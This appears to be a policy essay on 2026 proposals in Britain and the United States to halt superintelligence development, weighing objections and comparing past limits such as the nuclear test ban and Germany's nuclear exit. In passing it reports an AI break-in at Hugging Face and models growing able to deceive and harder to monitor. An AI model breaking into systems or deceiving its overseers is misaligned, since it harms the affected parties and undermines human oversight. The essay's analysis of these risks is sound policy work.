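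Many members of Congress had no such preparation. On 9 September they mostly asked for things that need no draft, such as a special session, talks or a new agency. Cruz and Klobuchar's proposal still had no published text when The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported on it a week later. This fits the idea that campaigners supply a proposal and events make it urgent. Campaigning alone looks too slow to explain the requests in September, because signatures on ControlAI's British statement had come in more slowly that spring.

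Better AI may have been the main cause of legislators' concern. Less capable models could not have broken into Hugging Face, and insiders would have had less to warn about. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Growing capabilities explain why this happened in 2026 rather than 2023. Although OpenAI had just released a more capable model that was harder to monitor, growing capabilities are a much weaker explanation for why Congress went from quiet to alarmed between 4 and 9 September.

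The effects of incidents, warnings and campaigning cannot be separated any more precisely by their timing, because too much happened at once. Amodei's warning was partly a response to the July incident. American legislators were also about to campaign for the November election, which gave them a reason to speak up about a subject in the news. The House had only four working days left to act on it.

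Comparing the legislators' names would give better evidence. If most of the MPs and peers who backed Sobel's bill in September had signed ControlAI's statement before July, campaigning probably recruited them and events probably persuaded them to ask for more. If most had not signed by then, the incidents and warnings probably reached people the campaign had not.

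## Why do governments and many legislators still refuse?

Neither the British government nor the Trump administration supports a halt, but their reasons differ. British ministers accept that superintelligence may be dangerous but prefer to deal with the danger in other ways. President Trump told Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Many legislators are worried, but they think a halt would fail or do more harm than good.

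### Would a halt hand the lead to China?

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, who heads a Washington technology policy think tank, said in a statement from ITIF (2026) that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did. He argued that America would lose its lead in a technology that matters for its economy and security, while the danger would remain. Ten days later, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development, according to Murphy's (2026) *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Trump similarly claimed that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

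Even someone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone should take Castro's argument seriously. If China would build it anyway, an American halt would change who builds it first, and perhaps when, but wouldn't prevent it. If Chinese developers are a year behind, the halt would delay the first superintelligence by about a year, plus whatever time they lose without American models to learn from. Supporters of a halt have to show that the extra time would be useful, or that stopping first would make an agreement with China more likely.

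Supporters of a halt have a best reply to the fear of losing a race to China, which is that being first only helps a country if it can control what it builds. People who expect control to work have good reason to fear a superintelligence that obeys the Chinese government, but if they expect it to fail, they gain little from the United States building one first.

Both sides can quote China's statements. Two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back with technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". Mint adds that Chinese AI executives have generally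 not asked for a slowdown.

But the editorial also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, and China's internet regulator has told developers to watch for loss of control. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that Guo was answering a question that mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security. Objecting to that claim is different from rejecting a halt that would bind both countries equally.

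LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes what the United States might have to concede to get such a halt. China would agree to ban recursive self-improvement, and in return the United States would let it buy computer chips on equal terms. China would have a reason to accept, because it may otherwise end up permanently in second place. LawAI admits that Chinese systems might then catch up or even take the lead, and thinks any safety deal would probably require parity. This is unlikely to reassure legislators who oppose a halt because they think it would help China.

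### Growth, medicine and security

Castro also argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, analysts at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cite a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), they also point out a tension in Sanders's programme, since he wants to fund public benefits from the profits of an industry whose growth he would restrict. In *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) adds that companies need the newest AI to defend themselves against hacking.

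The British government made a similar case in January, when Baroness Lloyd answered the Lords debate on a moratorium. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, she said the country's resilience depended on being competitive and that it mattered who builds the models. She listed more than £500 million for British AI companies and five "growth zones" for data centres. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) describes this strategy as her way of dismissing the moratorium.

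Supporters of a halt reply that most of these benefits do not require superintelligence. ControlAI's British statement praises specialised AI for science and medicine. Marcus, who opposes the American bill, recommends wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that would let narrow tools continue. Under that wording, developers could build more general and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority that they can control them. The reply is a better defence of Aguirre's wording than of the bill, because the bill's pause depends on how much computing a developer uses and so could apply to a large model for designing drugs.

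Some benefits might really need superintelligence, and a halt would delay them. Ignoring everything except lives, a halt of T years is worth its cost if

Δp × L > T × b

where Δp is how much the halt lowers the probability of catastrophe, L is the number of lives a catastrophe would take, and b is the number of lives superintelligence would otherwise save each year. If L is 8 billion and the halt lowers the risk by one percentage point, it saves 80 million lives on average. If superintelligence would have saved 10 million lives a year, the halt is worth it for up to eight years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show why the China argument matters so much to the others. If China would build superintelligence on the same schedule anyway, Δp is close to zero and no halt is worth much.

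### Can a law define superintelligence?

Raus objects that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition. Marcus thinks the sponsors are naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and he thinks authoritarian governments could exploit the ambiguity.

Drafters have two main options, both with serious problems. One is to define superintelligence by what it might do, such as disempowering humanity. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that this fails because the law has to act before the harm, and because companies can satisfy a vague rule while defeating its purpose. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person.) The paper recommends setting clear thresholds for things that come before the harm, as nuclear treaties did.

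But earlier signs also appear in products that people already use, which is Reason's complaint about the American bill. Those signs can also be vague. One is the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research, and according to Reason, people could dispute whether the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic would count.

Supporters of a halt can answer that legislators often draw a line before experts agree. Britain limited embryo research to 14 days without settling when a person begins. The American bill's limit on computing power is just as arbitrary, but officials could apply it. So the lack of a perfect definition is a better argument against particular drafts than against every halt. Legislators still have to decide how many useful systems they are willing to give up.

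The White House has made drafting a ban a little harder. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to propose a legal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If Congress adopted that usage, a bill to ban superintelligence could look like a bill to ban all AI.

### Could anyone check that other countries complied?

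An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips but cannot easily tell what they are computing. Machines that answer customers' questions can be switched to training a forbidden system within hours. Developers can also copy software, which adds to Lord Markham's worry that a secret project would be easy to hide. Raus also sees little chance that China would obey a halt.

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China signed the call, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*.

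Supporters point to the chips, which come from a few suppliers. LawAI's trade might help, since the United States could threaten to cut off the supply if China cheated, though the threat would weaken as China stockpiled chips. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, reminded the Assembly that Cold War rivals had also come to see the need to manage shared dangers. When he spoke, American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for raising concerns about AI with each other. Such a channel would be useful in an emergency, but it falls far short of inspections.

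How hard a treaty would be to verify also depends on what it forbids. Inspectors could probably find a very large data centre, but a ban on recursive self-improvement would require them to tell whether an AI or a person had designed the next model, which would be much harder. No treaty limits AI training yet, so nobody has tried such inspections in earnest.

### Is the danger speculative?

Trump told the Assembly that people who once said "we'll all be dead in 12 years" from global warming were now saying the same about AI. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces the remark to a 2018 UN report on the danger of warming passing 1.5 degrees Celsius, which did not predict that everyone would die. Even if the comparison were accurate, it would be weak evidence about AI, because a false alarm about one danger does not make another unlikely.

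Castro makes a more careful version of the same objection, arguing that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, so a ban would give up real benefits to avoid harms that may never happen. Marcus thinks the bill neglects current harms in favour of hypothetical ones. British legislators must also choose which to prioritise. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, mentions a false AI intelligence report that could have led to a military conflict, a case that no definition of superintelligence would cover.

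Supporters can reply that nobody can observe human extinction before it happens, so the evidence for it has to be indirect. A UN scientific panel examined the Hugging Face break-in and warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, Borenstein reports. Accused of alarmism, Sanders said he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams.

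The calculation above suggests that even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify drastic measures, but the same reasoning could justify banning almost anything to which someone attaches a small probability of disaster. Legislators therefore need reason to believe the probability estimate and to think that a less drastic precaution would not work as well. Guterres already had the panel's report when he spoke, and he asked for "responsible pacing" and more safeguards rather than a halt.

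### Who would gain power?

Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could be very dangerous but objects to giving a Cabinet department the power to decide which systems may proceed. It warns that those decisions would become political and questions whether Washington would make them well. It cites the Postal Service, which lost $9 billion in 2025, and the passenger railway Amtrak, but concedes that these examples prove nothing about an AI regulator. Thierer and Thielman also see a threat to freedom of speech.

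A halt could strengthen the largest AI companies too. During a pause, they could keep selling their existing models, while newcomers could not build competing ones. Once the pause ended, the largest companies would find it easiest to pay for lawyers and safety tests. People who distrust both the government and the industry may therefore have two reasons to dislike the American bill.

Supporters of a halt reply that power is already concentrating without one. Guterres described an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a handful of companies and individuals, and whoever controlled a superintelligence would presumably have far more. Voters can at least remove a government. This is a good argument against leaving AI companies alone, but it supports strictly regulating them or breaking them up as much as it supports a halt.

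The ban itself would also give officials less discretion than its critics suggest, because a president could not grant permits to allies if nobody were allowed to build superintelligence. The opportunities for favouritism come mostly from the rest of the bill, which provides for charters and for approval of each advanced system. A bill that only banned superintelligence would avoid much of this objection, although someone would still have to decide what counts as superintelligence.

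### What ministers hear, and from whom

Legislators and ministers also refuse for reasons that have little to do with these arguments. Breese reports that Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister in the Cabinet, said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal.

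John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed, and a developer that uses other people's work without permission will probably be sued rather than prosecuted. Copyright holders can also sell permission to use their work, however capable the model is. Narayan's own government is trying to get data centres built faster. If Britain really had banned superintelligence, ministers would give up very little by saying so in a bill.

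Narayan's department may refuse partly because it promotes AI as well as overseeing it, and a halt would make it restrict an industry it is trying to attract. A halt would also need a new power and somebody to hold it. British policy leaves most regulation to existing bodies, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, which deal with AI where people use it. None of them is responsible for stopping anyone from developing a model.

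The department also hears mostly from that industry. lgonza and a co-author searched British ministers' published lists of meetings from October 2024 to December 2025, along with the register of consultant lobbyists. They found more than 530 meetings on AI policy between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, 314 of 350 meetings were with industry and 36 were with everyone else. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37.

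The count has several limits:

- It covers only the meetings that ministers disclose. Companies also talk to MPs, political advisers and officials, so the true total is higher.
- The comparison with ControlAI is uneven, as lgonza and the co-author acknowledge, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers while companies went to ministers.
- A meeting about electricity for a data centre could count as much as one about safety tests.
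- The figures for the technology department do not quite add up. One comparison gives 28 meetings for all non-industry voices, where the ratio implies 36.
- The count ends nine months before Sobel introduced his bill, so it cannot show that anyone lobbied against it.

The pair's ties to ControlAI matter less here, because anyone can check the count against the published records. But meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and a government that wants investment would probably meet many of them even if the companies never asked for anything. So the figures are better evidence of whose concerns ministers know well than of who persuaded them.

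In Washington, Republican leaders have controlled which bills reach the floor. Johnson said in March that America would win the AI race if the government resisted the "siren song of control", according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. He wanted a national framework that relied on existing structures. On 1–2 September all the G20 members, including Britain and China, endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators just for AI, Forkast reports. A day later, Sanders and Casar proposed a new department for AI.

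### Do weaker measures help or hinder a halt?

On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection:

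1. Controls inside the company track what its models can do, including in hacking and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

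The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard notes that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method.

On 3 December the White House announced a timetable. By the end of the year, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for the controls, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

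A company could meet all these deadlines and still build superintelligence, because the accord sets no capability level at which development must stop. Some supporters of a halt fear that such measures reduce the pressure for one. A legislator with worried voters can cite the auditors and do nothing more, and the public may assume that someone is in charge. Sanders objected to this approach before the accord existed, saying that a driver heading for a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator, and that technology executives should not write their own rules.

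Others think weaker measures build the expertise a halt would need. A ban on recursive self-improvement would be hard to enforce without people who know how to inspect an AI company's research. A moratorium that ends when developers prove their systems safe, as Aguirre proposes, needs a "capable independent authority" to judge the proof. Auditors could learn some of this work under the accord. Officials may also learn from the voluntary process that Trump set up in June, which, according to ExecutiveGov, lets developers share models with the government before release.

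The early evidence does not strongly support the fear. Casar proposed his narrower bill on recursive self-improvement six weeks after the accord, and the new Congress will have more members who want to regulate AI. But Casar was already committed. The members the accord might satisfy are those who were worried in September but had not yet backed anything, and nobody has counted them.

Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would do more to prepare for a halt than the accord does, because it would build up expertise inside a federal department. Under the accord, companies choose their own auditors, so much of what the auditors learn may stay with private firms. The Associated Press reports that the American government's centre for testing AI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

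The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its commitments into law. Democratic committee chairs could start from that sentence in January, when they will also be able to ask the companies whether they met the December deadline. Under the accord, if an auditor later reports that a company's controls do not work, that company's board decides whether to stop.

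## When has a fast change of opinion led to limits on a technology?

Governments that refuse to limit a technology sometimes reverse themselves within a few years or even months. The American drug law that followed the thalidomide story is one example, but it mainly required companies to test their products. Four other cases come closer to a halt, because governments stopped something that people were already doing or about to do: nuclear tests in the atmosphere, modified crops in Europe, nuclear power in Germany, and social media for children in Australia. Because all four ended in a limit, they can show how a change of opinion turns into a rule, but not how often this happens.

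### Nuclear tests in the atmosphere

In the early 1950s most people knew little about fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was far larger than the bomb's designers had expected, and fallout landed on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Nuclear Museum calls the test the worst radiological disaster in American history.

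Governments responded to the growing alarm before they had a treaty. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both suspended nuclear testing under an informal moratorium, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The moratorium had lasted almost three years between enemies on little more than goodwill, but either country could end it at any time.

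The new tests brought back fallout, which renewed public pressure for a treaty. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis took the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, giving their leaders another reason to want an agreement. American documents published by the National Security Archive show that negotiators also considered world opinion, pressure from allies and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries.

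The United States and the Soviet Union had tried since 1958 to ban every kind of test, and had failed largely because underground tests were hard to verify. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test by collecting the radioactive debris that drifted across borders, but an underground test mostly just shook the ground, and seismologists at the time could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets worried that they would spy. According to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspections, and the final talks then took only 12 days.

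Both governments also gave up little under the narrower treaty. They could keep developing weapons through underground tests, so neither had to trust the other with anything vital. The treaty addressed the harm that frightened the public but did not stop the arms race.

President Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. Democrats held about two-thirds of the seats, but Fascinating Politics' *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025) points out that many Democratic senators were moderates or conservatives, mostly from the South, so he also needed Republican votes. The JFK Library describes him spending two months winning over "a fearful public and a divided Senate". People who feared fallout also feared the Soviet Union, and Kennedy had to persuade them that the treaty would not increase the Soviet threat.

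On 24 September 1963 the Senate approved the test ban treaty by 80 votes to 19. It needed 66 votes, two-thirds of the 99 cast, so it passed with 14 to spare, according to Realtime 1960s' *U.S. Senate Votes to Ratify Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty took effect on 10 October, more than nine years after the Bravo test but less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty has lasted for more than 60 years, and over 100 other countries have joined it. Physics Today's *Limited Test Ban Treaty signed* (2015) mentions only one or two violations. But France and China never signed, and they kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Diplomats did not finish negotiating a ban on all tests until the 1990s, and the United States has not ratified it.

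Rivals might make a similar agreement on superintelligence, limiting the largest training runs but leaving automated research alone. Inspectors could probably find very large data centres, as they could tests in the open air, but recursive self-improvement would be hard to check, like tests underground. That kind of compromise worked well for fallout because atmospheric tests caused nearly all of it. With superintelligence, however, the automated research left out of the agreement may matter most.

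### Modified crops in Europe

In 1996 few Europeans had any experience of genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory. That year two British supermarket chains began selling purée labelled as made from GM tomatoes, and met little protest.

Two events in the same year changed public opinion about genetically modified food. In March, the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. In the autumn, genetically modified soybeans began to arrive from America. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not easily avoid them.

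The Pew Charitable Trusts list BSE among several unrelated food scares that shook confidence in food safety and left Europeans wary of modified food. Modified crops had not caused BSE or made anyone ill, but people who had just learned that officials were wrong about beef had some reason to doubt them about soybeans. Distrust of technology companies over social media could likewise carry over to AI without any accident involving AI.

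Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, found less support for genetically modified food in 1999 than in 1996. A later round found that most Europeans thought it "of little value and dangerous for society", according to a Nature Biotechnology report reproduced in GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003). Seifert (2006) observes in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public* that several countries went through the controversy at almost the same time. This helped opponents because European governments decide on new crops together, so alarm in a single country would not have been enough.

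Some supermarkets acted before governments did. The British frozen-food chain Iceland announced in 1998 that it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand products, and bigger chains followed in 1999. Granovetter's thresholds may fit these companies better than they fit most parliaments, because a supermarket doesn't need a majority to act, and each chain that dropped the ingredients made the remaining ones more conspicuous.

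The European Union then stopped approving new modified crops, without passing a law to do so. Companies already needed its approval before they could sell a new modified crop, and it stopped giving approvals in October 1998. In 1999, several governments said they would block further approvals until Europe had stricter rules on labelling and tracing ingredients. The Pew Charitable Trusts note that the European Commission approved no new modified food or crop until 2004, despite a general scientific consensus that these products posed no safety risk.

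In this case, a licensing system became a moratorium because officials stopped granting licences. That gives legislators who want a halt a reason to support licensing for advanced AI, even if the bill never mentions superintelligence, and gives AI companies a reason to fight a licensing bill that looks moderate.

Public opinion's role in causing the freeze is disputed. The American government argued that the freeze rested on political concerns and had nothing to do with health or safety (Times Higher Education, 2006). *Seeds, food and trade wars* (2004), which compares polls from both sides of the Atlantic, calls any claim that the trade dispute came directly from public opinion "tenuous". It suggests that interest groups on each side stirred up the dispute while saying the public agreed with them. Both accounts could be partly right, since politicians often learn what the public thinks from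 the people who campaign in its name.

The freeze covered approvals, but research shrank too. According to a report reproduced by GMWatch, field trials of modified crops in the European Union fell by 87 percent between 1998 and 2003, and two-thirds of large agricultural science companies cancelled at least one project. Joyce Tait of Edinburgh University expected early research to keep moving overseas. Supporters of a halt can cite this as evidence that closing a market slows development, though opponents can argue from the same case that development goes elsewhere.

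In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the European Union's freeze on approving genetically modified crops. The EU then brought in rules on labelling and tracing, and in May 2004 it approved a modified sweetcorn made by Syngenta, according to GMWatch's *Monsanto scientist helped author GM guide*. The approval ended the freeze after about five and a half years, before the WTO ruled against it in 2006.

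Reuters' *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed* (2006) reports that the WTO ruling also went against six countries' bans on genetically modified varieties that had European approval. But Lieberman and Zito, in *Contested frames*, note that the WTO found "undue delays" and imposed no sanctions. Four years later, genetically modified food was still hard to find in European shops. GMWatch's *Europe steadfast in rejecting GMOs* reports that a clear majority of governments had voted in 2005 to keep the national bans.

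The formal moratorium ended as planned when its conditions were met, but most of its effect continued. Shoppers could easily reject modified food because ordinary food was just as good and about as cheap. If an AI moratorium ended the same way, its effect would probably not last, because customers would want the better product.

### German nuclear power

Germans had argued about nuclear power for three decades before the Fukushima accident, sometimes violently. A centre-left government under Gerhard Schröder passed a law, in effect from 2002, to close the country's reactors by the early 2020s. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition reversed the closure plan. Her government gave each of the 17 reactors eight to 14 more years of operation in return for a tax on nuclear fuel, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Germany votes to dump nuclear power* (2011).

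On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and several reactors overheated. Within days Merkel suspended the extension, and operators shut down Germany's seven oldest reactors. She also appointed an expert commission, and on 30 May her coalition accepted its findings and agreed to abandon nuclear power completely (Bellona, 2011).

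The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the law on 30 June, 111 days after the earthquake, by 513 votes to 79 with eight abstentions. The upper house cleared it on 8 July, according to *German parliament backs nuclear exit by 2022* (2011). The law closed eight reactors at once and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022.

Merkel said the Fukushima accident had made her re-evaluate the risks of nuclear power. The earthquake had not made German reactors more dangerous, but it was reasonable to learn something from seeing a rich, technically advanced country lose control of a plant. This does not fully explain Germany's decision to give up nuclear power, because other governments saw the same accident. Switzerland also decided to give it up, while France, Britain and the United States kept it.

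Germany differed in how much its politicians had already done toward a nuclear exit. DW notes that the timetable was similar to the one in Schröder's law. The Social Democrats and Greens had wanted an exit for years, and the only party to vote against the bill, the Left, did so because it wanted a faster one. "This phaseout is also our phaseout," said the Social Democrats' leader, Sigmar Gabriel, in The Local's *Parliament backs nuclear energy phaseout*. After Fukushima, only the government had to change its position, because most of the opposition already supported an exit.

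That government also had elections to think about. Merkel began her reversal less than two weeks before votes in two German states, according to a news report in *Germany votes to end nuclear power* (What Should Be on the Front Page, 2011), and an opposition leader accused her coalition of acting "merely to preserve power". The elections are a good explanation for the speed of the first step, but a weaker one for the law, because the Bundestag voted over three months later. By then, however, Merkel's party had lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had run for more than half a century, to a coalition under a Green premier, which would have removed any doubt she had that voters cared.

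The long opposition probably mattered most, because it explains why the same accident had such different effects in different countries. The accident and the elections explain why the change came in 2011.

Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors survived several changes of government. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to an energy shortage, Germany kept its last three reactors running a few months past the deadline, then closed them in April 2023.

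Germany's decision after Fukushima, the fastest of these four, largely restored an old law, which may be the most useful detail for a halt. An earlier parliament had already set a timetable and worked out whether the country could manage without reactors, so legislators did not have to do so in the weeks after the accident. The superintelligence bills in London and Washington could similarly prepare legislators for a later decision, even if neither passes. But Germany also had two established parties that had already voted for a nuclear exit and borne any political consequences. No large party in Britain or the United States has done that for a halt.

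### Social media for children in Australia

Until recently, Australia's only age limit on social media was the platforms' own minimum of 13. The platforms had adopted it because of an American law, and children could easily get around it. In November 2023 an opposition politician, David Coleman, proposed a bill that would only have required the government to test age-checking technology. The bill failed, but the government funded a trial in May 2024.

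About a year after Coleman proposed his bill, Parliament passed a ban. *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, a briefing for the Australian parliament (Fraser and Griffiths 2024), describes how support grew. Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* had intensified the discussion, and news organisations launched campaigns. In June 2024 the government backed a ban for under-16s. The opposition promised one within 100 days of taking office, and state premiers made similar commitments.

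No single disaster led to Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, and leaders seem to have moved at least as early as the public did. Support for the ban was 61 percent in August 2024 and 77 percent in November, according to YouGov's *Support for under-16 social media ban soars to 77% among Australians*. The government had declared its support two months before the August poll. Some of the rise may have come from both main parties telling voters that the ban was a good idea.

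Parliament then dealt with the bill in eight days:

- **21 November.** The government introduced the bill, and the Senate sent it to a committee.
- **22 November.** The committee stopped taking submissions, which it had asked people to keep to one or two pages.
- **26 November.** The committee's report was due. It had to be written before a transcript of the previous day's hearing was ready.
- **27 November.** The House of Representatives passed the bill by 102 votes to 13, according to CP24's *Australia's House of Representatives passes bill that would ban young children* (2024).
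- **28 November.** The Senate passed it by 34 to 19, in what InnovationAus' *Australia gets world-first social media age ban* describes as the last hour of the parliamentary year.

Almost everyone who wrote to the committee complained about the rush, according to Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*.

### What Australian legislators knew

Legislators had evidence of harm from social media, but little evidence that a ban would reduce it. Susan Sawyer of the Murdoch Children's Research Institute told the committee about a study that had followed 1,200 young people in Melbourne from the age of eight. It found that the link between social media and depression was clearest among girls aged 10 to 13, especially those who spent more than two hours a day on it. Another Australian study that Fraser and Griffiths cite found that heavier use went with more depressive symptoms, but the researchers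 warned that they could not show which caused which.

Fraser and Griffiths concluded that there was "limited evidence" that a blanket ban was the best solution. A parliamentary inquiry that reported three days before the bill appeared did not recommend an age limit. More than 140 researchers signed a letter calling a ban "too blunt an instrument". The eSafety Commissioner, who would have to enforce the law, worried that children would move to less safe services or hide what they were doing.

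Few supporters claimed that the proof was complete. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, argued that some children also get around the laws on alcohol and cigarettes, and that this is no reason to abolish those laws. Officials reported that parents were tired of fighting over phones and wanted a rule they could point to. After the vote, the government conceded on Anthony Albanese's website that the laws were novel but said doing nothing was "simply not an option".

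Legislators who back a halt to superintelligence development reason much like those who supported Australia's social media age limit. Both want to act before the evidence is complete because waiting seems worse. The argument worked better in Australia because adults lost only some privacy and the people who lost their accounts were too young to vote. Parliament could also repeal the law if it turned out to be a mistake, and children under 16 could then sign up again immediately.

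Australia's parliament saved time by leaving difficult questions to the regulator and the minister. The bill required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, but did not define those steps. The regulator would write guidelines, and the minister could decide which platforms to include. Nobody had to comply for at least a year.

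### Did the Australian ban work?

The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. By mid-January, platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted more than 4.7 million accounts, according to *Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026). That is a large number for a country of about 27 million people, but it doesn't show how many children stopped using the platforms, because a child can have several accounts and open new ones. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed parents and children before the ban and again about three months after it began.

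| Children aged 10 to 15 and their parents | Before the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who said most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who supported the ban at least somewhat | 68.6% | 68.1% |

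The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth. Half of the children who kept one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had guessed their age wrongly. Only 7 percent had used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, according to Perrino (2026), in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*.

South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) reports a worse figure from a British study, which found that 85 percent of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media three months into the ban. That study covered older children, and it counted use, which doesn't always require an account. Most children told eSafety that the ban had made no difference to them. Jahangir and Scott report no clear fall in complaints about cyberbullying, though three months is a short time in which to expect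 one.

Fewer children now think everyone else is online, which is a more encouraging result for supporters. Parents also felt less pressure to allow what other families allowed. If children use social media mainly because their friends do, a modest early fall in use could lead to a larger one. eSafety plans further surveys up to two years after the ban began, which should show whether that happens.

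The Australian government has responded to weak compliance with its social media ban by doubling the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million and letting the regulator demand documents and question employees. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected court action over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*). Meta said in early December that it had removed just over 1.5 million accounts in the first year, and the country's top court has heard Reddit's challenge to the law (The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*).

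A halt could not tolerate this much evasion. If a fifth of the children with accounts give them up, the ban has done roughly a fifth of its job. But a single company that ignored a halt could build the thing that everyone else had agreed not to build. Suppose five companies were able to do it and each had a 90 percent chance of obeying the law, independently of the others. The chance that all five would obey is

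0.9^5 ≈ 0.59,

or 59 percent. Inspectors would have an easier job with five companies than Australia has with millions of children, so each company's chance of obeying might be much higher than 90 percent. Even so, a law on superintelligence would need its enforcement worked out before it took effect, which is the part that Australia postponed.

### How quick were these changes?

The final stage was usually quick, but in three of the four cases the worry behind it was much older.

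| Limit | Older source of worry | Last push | Last push to decision | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Fallout from 1954 onwards | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 11 months | More than 60 years so far |
| Modified crops in Europe | Little before 1996 | BSE and the first soybeans, 1996 | About two years | Five and a half years, with national bans continuing |
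| German nuclear power | Three decades of protest | Fukushima, March 2011 | 111 days | Until the last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Accounts for under-16s in Australia | Several years of concern about phones and mental health | Party leaders' support, mid-2024 | About five months | One year so far |

Germany and Australia acted fastest. In both countries the main government and opposition parties voted the same way, so opponents had no powerful ally to delay the bill. The main parties in Britain and the United States have no such agreement on a halt. Persuading one party leader to support it might therefore achieve more than another hundred signatures from backbenchers, particularly if the other side's leader then had to choose between agreeing and defending the AI companies.

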